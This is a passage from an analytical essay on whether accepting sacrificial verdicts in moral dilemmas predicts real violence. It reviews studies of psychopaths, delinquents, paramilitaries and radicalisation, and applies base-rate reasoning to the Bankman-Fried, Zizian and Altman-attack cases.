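| Killing one person to save several | 74% | 63% | 61% |
| All direct physical harm | 58% | 49% | 46% |
| Indirect harm and rule-breaking | 73% | 79% | 59% |

For every ten killings they judged, the calm psychopaths accepted between one and two more than the inmates without psychopathy. Both psychopathic groups were also more willing to accept indirect harm, but some of those stories involved cheating on taxes, so the result partly reflects their acceptance of dishonesty.

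Koenigs and colleagues thought that Cima and colleagues had missed the effect by testing too few men and setting the cutoff score for psychopathy too low, at 26. The ten Wisconsin inmates who scored between 26 and 29 accepted indirect harm exactly as often as the inmates without psychopathy.

The result from Koenigs and colleagues is fragile too. The difference between the calm psychopaths and the ordinary inmates over killing one to save several was only just statistically significant. To show that calm and anxious psychopaths differed from each other, the researchers compared the total numbers of yes and no answers. This treats ten answers from one man as if ten men had given one each, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They also had no comparison group from outside prison, so they couldn't test whether criminals differ from everyone else.

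In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) tested 60 male offenders in German prisons and psychiatric institutions. (This Hauser is not Cima's co-author.) Half of the men scored 25 or more on the checklist. The men's total scores were unrelated to how acceptable they found the sacrifices or how likely they said they were to make them.

Men who scored high on the parts of the checklist that cover charm, lying and manipulation were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice. Those who scored high on lack of remorse and empathy gave fewer utilitarian verdicts, the opposite of what Bartels and Pizarro's work with students would suggest. Hauser and colleagues fitted 17 statistical models to data from only 60 men, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. But PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths* describes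 a similar result in psychopathic patients, who were no more utilitarian than people without psychopathy. Patients with more severe psychopathy refused sacrifices more often.

One possible explanation for these results is that a callous person may not mind killing the man on the bridge, but may not mind the deaths of the five workers either, which would leave him no reason to push. Conway found both kinds of indifference in people with more antisocial traits. A small change in the story, or in who is answering, could therefore shift the results in either direction.

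Research outside prisons also casts some doubt on the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes an experiment in which American online workers judged either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own moral standards and in how they understand other people's.

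### The average across studies

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 17 samples of people who had answered sacrificial dilemmas and taken a psychopathy test. The average correlation between accepting the sacrifices and scoring high on psychopathy was 0.16. If half of a group accepted the sacrifices and half scored high on psychopathy, this correlation would mean that 58 per cent of those who accepted were high scorers, compared with 42 per cent of those who refused.

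Only two of the 17 samples were of offenders. Marshall and colleagues report a correlation of 0.02 in the Dutch study and 0.33 in the Wisconsin one, and the average of the two could easily be due to chance. The overall correlation therefore comes mostly from students and volunteers.

The average correlation for dilemmas may also be too high or too low. Marshall and colleagues found an average of 0.18 in published studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, including studies of moral reasoning, but only 0.03 in unpublished ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but we would expect it if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. The average may be too low because their table gives a correlation of −0.33 for one of Kahane and colleagues' experiments, which would mean that more callous people accepted fewer sacrifices. Kahane and colleagues had reported the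 opposite, so the minus sign looks like a mistake. Correcting it would raise the average for dilemmas to roughly 0.2.

Psychopathy predicts violence better than it predicts verdicts in moral thought experiments. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a review of earlier reviews with data on about 77,000 people, found an average correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and measures such as violent reoffending and self-reported aggression.

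These two averages allow a rough estimate of how well verdicts predict dangerousness. If the two are correlated only because each is correlated with psychopathy, the correlation between them would be the product of the two averages, 0.16 × 0.28, or about 0.045. In a group where half accept the sacrifice and half are more dangerous than average, about 52 per cent of those who accept it would be in the more dangerous half, against 48 per cent of those who refuse. The real figure would be higher if accepting sacrifices were also linked to dangerousness for some other reason, but there is little sign of this in the studies of offenders.

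### The reasons delinquents give

Psychologists have done much more research on how young offenders reason about moral questions. In 2006, Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents reasoned at a lower stage than other people their age, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This places the average delinquent below roughly three-quarters of their peers. The difference remained when they allowed for social class, sex, age and intelligence.

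The studies mostly used measures based on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages, which depend on a person's reasons rather than their answer. Delinquents who say that Heinz should steal the drug are more likely than others to reason that he will probably get away with it, or that his wife would do the same for him. Kohlberg placed arguments from the general welfare in the highest of his three levels, so young offenders are *less* likely than others to give the reasons a utilitarian philosopher would give.

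The link between immature moral reasoning and delinquency is larger than the one between psychopathy and the utilitarian verdict, but it doesn't show that poor reasoning leads to crime. The gap in reasoning between delinquents and other teenagers was especially large for delinquents in custody, and months in an institution where everybody thinks about punishment may affect how a teenager answers. Psychopathy in general doesn't seem to explain the link, since Marshall and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.10 between psychopathy and immature reasoning, which could be due to chance.

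### Colombian paramilitaries

*Outcome-oriented moral evaluation in terrorists* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2017) compared 66 former members of a right-wing paramilitary group in Colombia with 66 men from the same region who had no criminal background and were similar in age and education. The former paramilitaries had all been convicted of murder, with an average of 33 victims each.

The participants read 24 stories and rated what somebody did in each, from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). In one story Grace, on a tour of a chemical plant, puts white powder in her friend's coffee. The story has four versions, depending on whether Grace thinks the powder is sugar or poison and which it really is.

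| Grace thinks the powder is | It really is | What happens | How the paramilitaries judged Grace's act, compared with the other men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Sugar | Her friend is fine | About the same |
| Sugar | Poison | Her friend dies | Less permissible |
| Poison | Sugar | Her friend is fine | More permissible |
| Poison | Poison | Her friend dies | About the same |

The paramilitaries thought the failed attempt at murder was more permissible than the accidental poisoning, while men with no criminal background thought the opposite. Young children also tend to judge by results, as do patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain.

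Baez and colleagues did not test whether the terrorists were utilitarian, though they concluded that the men's "moral code prioritizes ends over means", which sounds like utilitarianism. Grace's poisoned coffee saves nobody, so the stories contain no greater good to weigh against the harm. The study included no sacrificial dilemmas, and a man who excuses a failed poisoning might well refuse to push someone off a bridge to save others.

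Most utilitarians would also disagree with the paramilitaries about Grace. When she pours what she believes is poison, she should expect someone to die, so a utilitarian who judges decisions by their expected results will condemn her. Some utilitarians judge acts only by their actual results, and they would have to say that the failed poisoning did no harm. But even they would have good reason to blame Grace and stop her from serving drinks, because she may succeed next time.

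Baez and colleagues also gave the stories to imprisoned murderers with no paramilitary background and found no significant difference between their judgements and those of the men without convictions. The Mind Hacks blog post *Not the psychology of Joe average terrorist* (2017) puts the number of these murderers at 13, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harm to be more permissible than other prisoners did, whereas the paramilitaries judged it unusually severely.

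A single score from the stories separated the paramilitaries from the men without convictions better than any measure of aggression, intelligence or skill at recognising emotions. It picked out 86 per cent of the paramilitaries, but also 16 per cent of the men without convictions. Baez and colleagues say their results cannot show whether such a test would predict who will become a terrorist.

### Answers given in prison

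Prisoners have more reason than students to guard their answers, because they may want to impress a parole board or suspect that their answers will end up in their files. Cima and colleagues tried to check whether the psychopathic men were lying by also asking them direct questions, such as how important it is not to steal. The men's scores were close to everyone else's. But a man hiding his real views would also say that stealing is wrong, so this check cannot rule out lying.

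The paramilitaries had confessed under a Colombian law that replaced their sentences with five to eight years in prison, and most of them were released in the year before the study was published. Baez and colleagues argue that men trying to please the authorities would have given more usual answers than these men did. This is a reasonable argument that they weren't pretending to be good. It doesn't rule out carelessness or fatigue, although the men did as well as the comparison group on tests of memory and reasoning.

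A more serious problem is that people in all these studies answered the questionnaire years after their crimes. A man who has killed has a strong motive to believe that killing can be justified. His trial, a long time among other offenders, and perhaps therapy might also have changed how he answers. To show that a verdict comes before violence, researchers would have to test many thousands of people and wait to see who hurt someone.

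Prisons also hold only the violent people whom the police have caught. Prisoners tend to be poorer and less educated than the rest of the population. Koenigs and colleagues simplified the wording for inmates who could not read well, and the average IQ in the German sample was 85. The worry about thought experiments is mostly about highly educated people who kill for a carefully argued cause, and such people would be rare in any of these samples.

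### What violent people say they believe

The dilemmas assume that the victim is innocent, but violent people often do not see their victims that way. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most people who hurt or kill somebody feel at the time that they are doing what they ought to do. For example, a father might beat his son to teach him respect, a man might stab somebody who has insulted his family, or a gang might attack a rival gang in retaliation.

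Fiske and Rai explain this through four moral motives, each tied to a kind of relationship: protecting the unity of a group, respecting rank, keeping things even, and giving people what is proportionate. Only proportionality, which can include weighing costs against benefits, resembles utilitarian thinking. Someone who bombs a city because he calculates that it will shorten a war has this motive. The father and the gang think in terms of authority and debts instead.

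The Colombian paramilitaries used the same moral language, describing the murder of thousands of drug addicts, prostitutes, gay people and homeless people as "social cleansing". A utilitarian would have to count each victim's welfare as equal to anyone else's, whereas the idea of cleansing treats their lives as worth nothing or less. The paramilitaries may not have believed this justification. Baez and colleagues point out that people often produce a moral argument afterwards to save face, and that only about 13 per cent of former fighters had joined for ideological reasons. Most had joined for money. Fiske and Rai's theory faces the same difficulty, because much of the evidence for what violent people felt comes from accounts given by them or their communities.

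Scott Atran and Jeremy Ginges study sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. In experiments they published with colleagues in 2007, Israeli settlers and Palestinians considered imaginary peace deals that required giving up something they held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding money to a deal did not reduce their anger or their support for violence against it, and sometimes increased both. They objected less if the other side also gave up something sacred, even when this brought them no material benefit. Philip Tetlock's participants reacted similarly when the hospital administrator weighed a child's life against money.

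In 2011 Ginges and Atran reported a survey and five experiments in the United States, Nigeria and the Middle East on when people approve of deadly force against another group. Approval depended little on how likely the violence was to succeed. They concluded that people think about war by following rules rather than by calculating results, which is nearly the opposite of utilitarian reasoning. Most participants had never killed anyone, so the findings concern public support for violence more than the thinking of people who carry it out.

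A person who fights for a sacred value thinks in a deontological way, in the sense that he puts some duty above the consequences. His duty differs from the one most deontological philosophers have in mind, which is a duty not to kill innocent people. Elizabeth Anscombe's absolute rule against murder, for example, would forbid attacks on civilians in defence of holy land. Whether someone is dangerous therefore depends little on the form of his reasoning and much more on which rules he thinks are absolute and whom they protect.

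The psychologist Albert Bandura was interested in how people with ordinary moral standards manage to do terrible things without feeling guilty. His answer was moral disengagement, which *Moral Disengagement Mechanisms and Armed Violence*, a study of Colombian guerrillas and paramilitaries, describes as a set of strategies for making immoral actions appear moral. Bandura listed eight:

- claiming that the act serves a worthy cause
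- comparing it with something worse that the other side has done
- giving it a harmless name
- saying that somebody in authority is responsible
- sharing the blame among a group
- ignoring or playing down the harm
- treating the victims as less than human
- saying that the victims brought it on themselves

Bandura linked some of this to utilitarian reasoning. He noted that people excuse violence by telling themselves that peaceful methods will not work and that their own violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. The argument for pushing the man off the footbridge has the same form, so someone looking for an excuse could use it. This gives some support to the fear that a thought experiment might contribute to violence.

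Bandura's other strategies are hard to combine with honest utilitarian thinking. Someone who adds up welfare has to look closely at the harm, count the victim as fully human and accept responsibility for the result, since orders from above don't change the total. People who use these strategies avoid the calculation or leave the victims out of it. Someone who says "one death is better than five" begins to disengage when they explain that the one deserved to die, but not if they simply remain upset about the death.

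### Radical opinions and radical acts

Most people who approve of violence never commit any. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko represent this with two separate pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) uses this model to organise its review of what makes people radical.

The opinion pyramid has people with no sympathy for a violent cause at the bottom, then sympathisers, then people who think the violence is justified, and at the top the few who feel a personal moral duty to take part. The action pyramid has people who do nothing at the bottom, then activists who stay within the law, then people who break the law for the cause, and terrorists at the top. Everyone has a place on both pyramids, and someone who believes it is their duty to fight may still do nothing. Wolfowicz and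 colleagues report that fewer than one in 100 people with radical views ever act on them violently.

The utilitarian verdict does not move a person up from the bottom of the opinion pyramid, because it supports no cause. A person who says that killing a particular minister would save thousands of lives has moved up to justifying violence, and one who adds that somebody has to do it and nobody else will is close to the top. Wolfowicz and colleagues stress that an attitude is a useful measure of radicalisation only if it is specific to the violence in question, just as attitudes towards the contraceptive pill were useful measures only if they were specific to the behaviour in question.

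Almost everyone who commits political violence probably held radical views beforehand, so opinions still matter. To compare their importance with that of other factors, Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies from 20 countries. They estimated the correlations of 101 factors with radical attitudes, 45 with radical intentions and 33 with radical behaviour. Most correlations were small or very small, and the largest were between 0.50 and 0.63.

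- Social background, such as age, education and income, generally had the weakest links with radicalisation. Even unemployment is an unreliable sign. One study of Palestinian terrorists found that 90 per cent had been in full-time work, compared with 60 per cent of the general population.
- A person's other attitudes and experiences usually had somewhat stronger links, but not strong enough for Wolfowicz and colleagues to expect much from programmes that try to change them.
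- Psychological traits and the factors that predict ordinary crime had the strongest links. Criminologists' usual list includes low self-control, thrill-seeking, criminal friends and a criminal record.

*Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*, a later summary from the organisation that published the review, concludes that ordinary crime prevention, such as community policing, may also help against extremism.

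One factor in the review was "moral neutralisation", the habit of finding excuses for breaking rules. Its link with radical attitudes was strongest in American samples. This habit is close to Bandura's idea, and it is a better candidate for a warning sign than a verdict on a trolley problem because it concerns how a person excuses real conduct.

Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they cannot show whether a factor came before the radicalisation or resulted from it. Many also relied on self-reported views and intentions, and somebody planning an attack is unlikely to report it on a survey. But the ranking agrees with the research on prisoners, in which psychopathy was linked more closely to violence than to any answer about sacrificing one person for five.

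## What single cases and base rates allow one to infer

People who fear strange moral arguments usually have somebody in mind, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the Zizians, or the man accused of firebombing the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said publicly that he would accept extreme gambles, and he turned out to have stolen from his customers. The Zizians are a small group whom the authorities link to six deaths. Only Bankman-Fried has been convicted of the conduct that made him notorious, and the claims by police and prosecutors about the others are still allegations.

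### Sam Bankman-Fried

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven charges. He is serving 25 years in prison. A judge refused him a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026), and in June three appeal judges unanimously upheld the conviction (Katersky, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). He has also applied for a presidential pardon, but a White House spokesperson told Grigera Naon (2026) that his chances were slight.

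Bankman-Fried insists that FTX was solvent and merely ran short of cash when its customers all withdrew their money at once. He points out that they are on course to get everything back. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, replies that this is largely because of a later rise in cryptocurrency prices and a lucky investment in the AI company Anthropic. The appeal court was not persuaded either, partly because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 that using an important lie to get somebody to sign a contract can be fraud even if the victim ends up no poorer.

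In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the new Earth did not interact with the old one, and he was willing to keep playing double or nothing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.2, but there is only a 1 in 840 chance that any Earths are left, in which case there would be 1,024.

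This record does include calculation of a kind that most people find alarming. According to a colleague's testimony, he saw no sound utilitarian defence of the rule against stealing, which links his thinking more closely to his crime. It seems reasonable to think that these views made the fraud easier for him.

Sam Bankman-Fried's moral views were not the only thing that could have led him to fraud. Idaho Business Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) quotes the appeal judges, who wrote that he used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments. Someone who controls billions of dollars of other people's money with very little supervision can be tempted to misuse it without holding any moral theory. The case also involved no physical violence, so it is evidence about fraud,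 where self-serving calculation seems most likely to do damage.

Many people who had shared Bankman-Fried's ideas were appalled. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give it away, wrote as FTX collapsed that the movement had long stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral limits. MacAskill said that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had not listened.

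### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Jack LaSota, who goes by "Ziz" and whom authorities describe as the group's leader. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as very bright young computer scientists with seemingly radical opinions on gender, AI and the treatment of animals, including whether to eat them. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

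The six deaths came in four incidents. In 2022 Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, died during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. On New Year's Eve that year, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead in their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was stabbed to death in January 2025. Days later, David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group, died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont.

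| Defendant | Main charges | Response, or state of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors want the death penalty |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; gun and drug offences in Maryland | Denies killing them, and has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself |
| Maximilian Snyder | Killing Lind | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
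| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | The 2022 attack on Lind; murder, over Borhanian's death | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty; repeated delays |
| Jack LaSota | Being an armed fugitive; gun and drug offences in Maryland | Denies leading a cult; will represent herself |
| Daniel Blank | Gun and drug offences in Maryland | His lawyer has tried to distance him from the others |

The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* explains why Dao and Leatham are charged with murder over the death of their own companion. California law makes people liable for a death that occurs while they are committing a serious crime, whether or not they meant to kill. None of the charges against LaSota in these reports is for a killing.

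The cases are moving slowly. Youngblut pleaded not guilty in September 2025 (WBUR, *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges*, 2025). Ten months later, her lawyer was still complaining that prosecutors had shared little of their evidence (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko only in June 2026 and believe she had help (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026).

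These reports devote one line to the group's beliefs, and none of them mentions an argument that killing any of the victims would save other people. The circumstances of the killings don't suggest one either. Lind was due to testify against Dao and Leatham. Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year, and they died a few hours after her mother texted her to try to make peace. Maland was taking part in a traffic stop. If the prosecutors are right about who was responsible, the motives could have been familiar ones, such as silencing a witness, a family quarrel or escaping arrest. Somebody who believes that animals' suffering matters as much as people's could in theory construct a calculation that favours violence, but these reports contain no sign of one.

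There is much more evidence of isolation. In 2019 the group protested in California against a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation close to LessWrong, so it was already in open conflict with the circle it had come from. The authorities allege that LaSota later faked her death to avoid charges from that protest. By February 2025 LaSota, Zajko and Blank were living in box trucks at the end of a dirt road in Maryland, where police found them with tactical gear and ammunition on their belts.

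Mental illness is also possible, though hard to judge. In March 2026 LaSota's lawyer asked for an evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial. According to Courthouse News, the lawyer said she had equated being a fugitive with being transgender and accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. The request is not a diagnosis, and it concerns her state of mind after a year in jail. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reports that she will now represent herself in the federal gun case.

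### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Police say that within an hour Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas, was at OpenAI's headquarters with a jug of kerosene, threatening to burn down the building. Nobody was hurt.

California prosecutors have charged him with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, and he also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges (Associated Press, 2026). In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026). Police suspected that he had help, so they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search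 For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

More of his alleged writings are public than in the Zizian cases. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) says he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which argued for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that his writings warned of "impending extinction". If these documents are his, he believed the stakes were enormous, and such a belief can make an argument for killing seem persuasive even to someone who admits he is probably wrong.

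According to the authorities, he wrote that if he was going to advocate killing he must "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. He also told Altman that surviving would be "a sign from the divine". The first remark is about integrity and the second is religious. The published passages contain no comparison of the number of people who would die with the number he would save, though the complete document may contain one.

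His lawyer, Diamond Ward, calls the case a property crime at best and says prosecutors have overcharged a vulnerable young man to please a billionaire. She says he is autistic and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. Courthouse News reports that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, and has more than one diagnosis. Prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. They say he planned the attack, but planning does not rule out psychosis, since a deluded person can still take practical steps such as booking a hotel and buying kerosene.

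Groups that share Moreno-Gama's fear of AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organisation. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote his essay against unlawful violence in response to the attack. These condemnations show what the movement's leaders think, but the leaders would have had reason to condemn the attack even if some of their followers disagreed, as a few of Yudkowsky's readers did.

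### How much a verdict could raise the risk

The FBI estimates that there were about 17,000 murders in the United States in 2024, or 5 for every 100,000 people. If we ignore murders with several culprits and killers with several victims, about 5 in every 100,000 people kill somebody in a given year. A verdict would indicate the greatest possible risk if all of those killers accepted it. The yearly risk among people who accept the verdict would then be 5 in 100,000 divided by the share of the population who accept it.

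For a verdict that half the population accepts, the answer is 10 in 100,000, which is twice the average. For one that a tenth accept, it is 50 in 100,000, or ten times the average. The shares that Awad and colleagues found for the trolley cases, and the share of LessWrong readers who chose torture over dust specks in 2012, give these limits:

| Verdict | Share who accept it | Highest possible risk among them, per 100,000 a year | Multiple of the average |
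|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the lever (switch) | 81% | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Diverting the trolley into one worker (loop) | 72% | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Pushing the man (footbridge) | 51% | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Torture rather than dust specks (LessWrong readers) | 22% | 22.6 | 4.5 |

The trolley figures are averages across 42 countries and the murder rate is American, so the numbers are approximate. The last row also assumes that LessWrong readers kill as often as other people, which is doubtful for a highly educated group.

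Even at the limit, almost nobody who gives one of these answers would ever kill anyone. At a constant rate of 5 in 100,000 a year, about 3 people in 1,000 would kill somebody during 60 years of adult life. Among people who would push the man off the footbridge, the figure could be at most 6 in 1,000.

The real difference must be far smaller than the limit, because some killers would surely refuse to push. If 60 per cent of killers would push the man, compared with 51 per cent of everybody, the yearly risk of killing someone would be 5.9 in 100,000 among those who would push and 4.1 among those who would not. Somebody using the verdict to prevent murders would have to watch about 17,000 people for a year to find one killer, compared with 20,000 if they picked people at random.

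The multiples in the table would be the same for assault or fraud, since they depend only on how common the verdict is. More people would be involved, because those crimes are much more common than murder, but the verdict would be no more useful for identifying offenders.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

All three cases became famous because something terrible happened, so they are a poor sample for learning what leads to such events.

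To find out whether a verdict goes with violence, we would need to count four groups: people who accept it and kill, people who accept it and don't kill, people who reject it and kill, and people who reject it and don't kill. Famous cases at best come from the first group, and they would exist even if the verdict made no difference. If killers were exactly as likely as other people to accept pushing the man, about 8,700 of the people who committed the roughly 17,000 American murders of 2024 would accept it, so there would be many true examples even without a link.

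Counting the second group changes what one can infer from Bankman-Fried's case. Many effective altruists accept much of the reasoning he accepted, give away a tenth of their income and defraud nobody. The other groups matter too. Bernard Madoff ran an even bigger fraud than FTX, but nobody blamed it on a theory of ethics, because he was not known to hold one.

Strange beliefs also make a crime more newsworthy. Most murders result from quarrels, robberies or domestic violence and get little attention outside the local area, whereas a murder linked to decision theory or AI can stay in national newspapers for years. The murders that people remember are therefore more likely than other murders to involve strange beliefs.

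Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the record. Investigators go through everything an accused person has written, and a remark that would have seemed insignificant beforehand can look like a warning. One of Moreno-Gama's 34 messages was ambiguous, and it looks ominous now. Nobody has checked as carefully how many ambiguous remarks the forum's peaceful members made.

The proper method is to record people's verdicts first and then see who becomes violent. We could try this with the 261 readers who chose torture in the 2012 LessWrong survey. At the ordinary American murder rate, we would expect 0.18 killers among 261 people over the 14 years since then. If those readers were at the limit of 4.5 times the average, we would expect 0.83. There would still be a 44 per cent chance that none of them had killed anyone, so finding no killers among them would prove very little.

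Suppose that people who would push the man are twice as likely to kill as people who would not. To have a good chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 70 killers in their sample, which means following some 140,000 people for ten years. Nobody has done a study like that, so claims that verdicts do or do not predict murder rest on weaker evidence.

### When a rare risk still matters

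The rarer a belief is, the more strongly it can predict killing. Suppose one person in 10,000 believes he has a personal duty to kill a particular individual, and all killers hold that belief. At a rate of one killer per 20,000 people a year, half of those who hold it would kill somebody within the year. No real belief predicts killing that well, but a very specific one could still be a serious warning in a way that a common one can't be. According to prosecutors, "Your Last Warning" names people and gives their addresses, whereas a fear that AI will cause human extinction or a belief that five lives outweigh one doesn't identify anyone.

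Even a small chance that each person will become violent can add up within a group. Fewer than one in 100 people with radical views ever act on them violently, according to Wolfowicz and colleagues. If each of 20 people in a group had a one in 100 chance of doing so, and their choices were independent, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one would. In practice their choices would not be independent, because members of a close group argue with one another, share weapons and money, and may copy or help whoever acts first. The same group could therefore commit no violence for years and then carry out several attacks in a row.

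Whether the Zizians are an example depends partly on whether chance could explain the violence. If the group had 30 members, which is only a guess, the chance that it would contain a killer over three years at the average murder rate is about 1 in 220. The United States has many thousands of small groups of friends with odd ideas, so some will include a killer by luck alone, and people who look for such a group after a murder will find one. But if the courts find that members were responsible for all four incidents, which happened in little more than two years, luck would be a very hard explanation to accept, and something about the group would have made violence more likely.

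The group's beliefs are one possible explanation for the violence. Others are life on the run, the guns, broken ties with parents and former friends, and the influence of whoever led the group, if anybody did. The four incidents aren't enough to separate these explanations, because the same few people were exposed to all these influences at once. It would be useful to compare them with people who read the same blogs and drew the same conclusions but kept their jobs, families and friends outside the group.

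Isolation probably matters most when members of a group treat the conclusion of an argument as an instruction. Someone who concludes that an innocent person ought to die will normally hear from a friend or relative that the conclusion is monstrous, and will look for the mistake. In an isolated group, everyone may already have accepted each step of the argument, and anyone who objects risks losing their only remaining friends. The same argument is then much more dangerous than in a philosophy seminar, although a questionnaire would record the same verdict in both places.
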